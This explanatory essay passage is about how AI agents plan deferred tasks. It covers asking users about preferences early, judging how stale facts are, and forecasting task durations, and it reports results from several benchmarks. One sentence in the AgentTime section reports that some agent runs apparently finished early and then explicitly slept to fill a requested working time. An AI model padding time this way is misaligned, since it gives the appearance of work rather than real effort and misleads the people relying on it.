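Branching on observations alone is not enough for some machines. Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues, in *Incremental Contingency Planning*, consider a Mars rover that is uncertain how long its tasks will take, how much energy and data storage they will need, and exactly where it is. A delay in one task can make a later one impossible even if nothing else goes wrong. *Generating Temporally Contingent Plans* describes a method that finds when such a delay would make the plan unsafe and inserts a branch at that point. Deferred plans need a similar branch in case their trigger never comes. For example, if the manager has not replied by 15:30, the assistant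 could ask the user what to do.

### Questions to ask before they matter

That branch is useless if the user will be on a flight at 15:30. The assistant would have to ask at 9:00, even though the answer doesn't affect what it is doing then. It can recognise that it needs to ask early only if its world model predicts what it will and won't know later.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of questioning Ask-to-Remember and introduces a benchmark for it. The benchmark's 20 simulated users have 284 hidden preferences in total, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helps each user with everyday tasks and may ask about preferences that the tasks do not require. A user reveals a hidden preference only if a question matches it. Later, while the user is offline, the agent can still read the earlier conversations and has to make a decision that depends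 on one of the preferences, such as whether to accept an invitation to a crowded event.

The table gives the share of later decisions that five of the eight tested models got right:

| Model | No advice about asking | Advised that it may ask | Told to ask in every session | Given the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0% | 13.3% | 24.9% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2% | 28.7% | 32.1% | 92.5% |
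| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.1% | 32.0% | 26.5% | 96.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4% | 21.3% | 18.2% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7% | 23.2% | 26.5% | 93.0% |

When the researchers told the models they could ask questions, six of the eight still asked fewer than one question in every seven sessions. When the researchers told them to ask in every session, seven did so, but only 6% to 10% of their questions matched a hidden preference. The models generally used the answers they got. The four that asked a meaningful number of questions on their own initiative had a success rate of at least 78% on the preferences they had learned.

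The test design partly explains the low scores in the first column. Wu and colleagues chose preferences that run against what a helpful agent would normally do, and kept a test only if an agent without the preference failed it. They also wrote the everyday tasks without reference to the preferences, so an agent often had few clues about what to ask. If only one question in ten gets a useful answer, asking is worthwhile only if that answer's later benefit to the user is more than ten times the bother of being asked a question.

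A deferred plan gives an agent much more information about what to ask, because the agent can simulate the errand in advance and find what is missing, such as the client's address. The benchmark gives agents no such plan, so it probably understates how well they could ask questions to prepare for a particular errand.

### How much time will have passed?

Knowing what to ask does not help with facts that will change after the answer. To judge whether a fact is still reliable, an agent has to know how long ago it learned the fact. A language model does no computation while it waits for input, so it cannot track how much time passes. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that when a new message arrives, the model could estimate the gap from the length of the input or from explicit times in it. While writing, it could in principle estimate the elapsed time from the number of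 tokens it has produced, given its generation speed.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take such gaps into account. In each conversation, the agent looked something up, and the user later asked a question that depended on it. The agent could rely on the earlier result or check again, and the better choice depended on the subject and how much time had passed. A share price goes out of date in minutes, for example, while a published regulation may stay current for years. The researchers kept 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed on the better choice. They scored each model by averaging its success rate on cases where people wanted a new check with its rate on cases where they did not, so guessing would score 50%.

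The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with timestamps on every message. The timestamps made most models check more often in both kinds of case. Models also checked more in longer conversations, which suggests that they partly used message count as a substitute for time. Further training on such examples greatly improved the small open models tested, so the weakness can be corrected. The models are also older than those now in use. But a planner at 9:00 has a harder task than these models had, because it has to judge how reliable a fact will be after a wait whose length it doesn't yet know.

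Some plans also require the agent to predict how long its own work will take. If a report has to be ready for a meeting at 15:00, the agent must decide when to start. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models from four families overestimated the time they needed by a factor of four to seven, often predicting minutes for tasks that took seconds.

Newer agents have done somewhat better on a different set of tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents to forecast how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and compared the forecasts with the time taken in separate runs that had no time limit. In another experiment, they asked the agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They also removed timestamps and other clues from the records of some finished runs and asked the agents how long those runs had taken. The table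 gives typical errors as factors, so 2× means twice or half the true figure.

| Agent | Error in forecasts | Forecasts that were too high | Runs within 5% of a requested time | Error afterwards, without time clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.9× | 66% | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.8× | 83% | 39% | 5.4× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.6× | 63% | 4% | 2.6× |

Fable made the best forecasts but was the worst at working for a requested time, so these are evidently separate abilities. An agent can stop at the right time without predicting anything, by checking a clock. Stopping on time also does not guarantee useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept.

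For a deferred plan, overestimating the time needed is usually safer than underestimating it. Suppose the report takes 10 minutes. An agent that expects it to take 30 will start at 14:30 and finish at 14:40, perhaps missing some late figures. An agent that expects it to take 3.4 minutes, which is too low by a factor of about 2.9, will finish more than six minutes into the 15:00 meeting. About a third of Astra's and Fable's forecasts were accurate or too low, so a designer should probably add a margin.

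For recurring jobs, the agent can avoid much of this guesswork by recording how long they took. With the time clues left in, the agents' estimates of how long finished runs had taken were close to the actual times. Sol's typical error, for example, was 1.07×.
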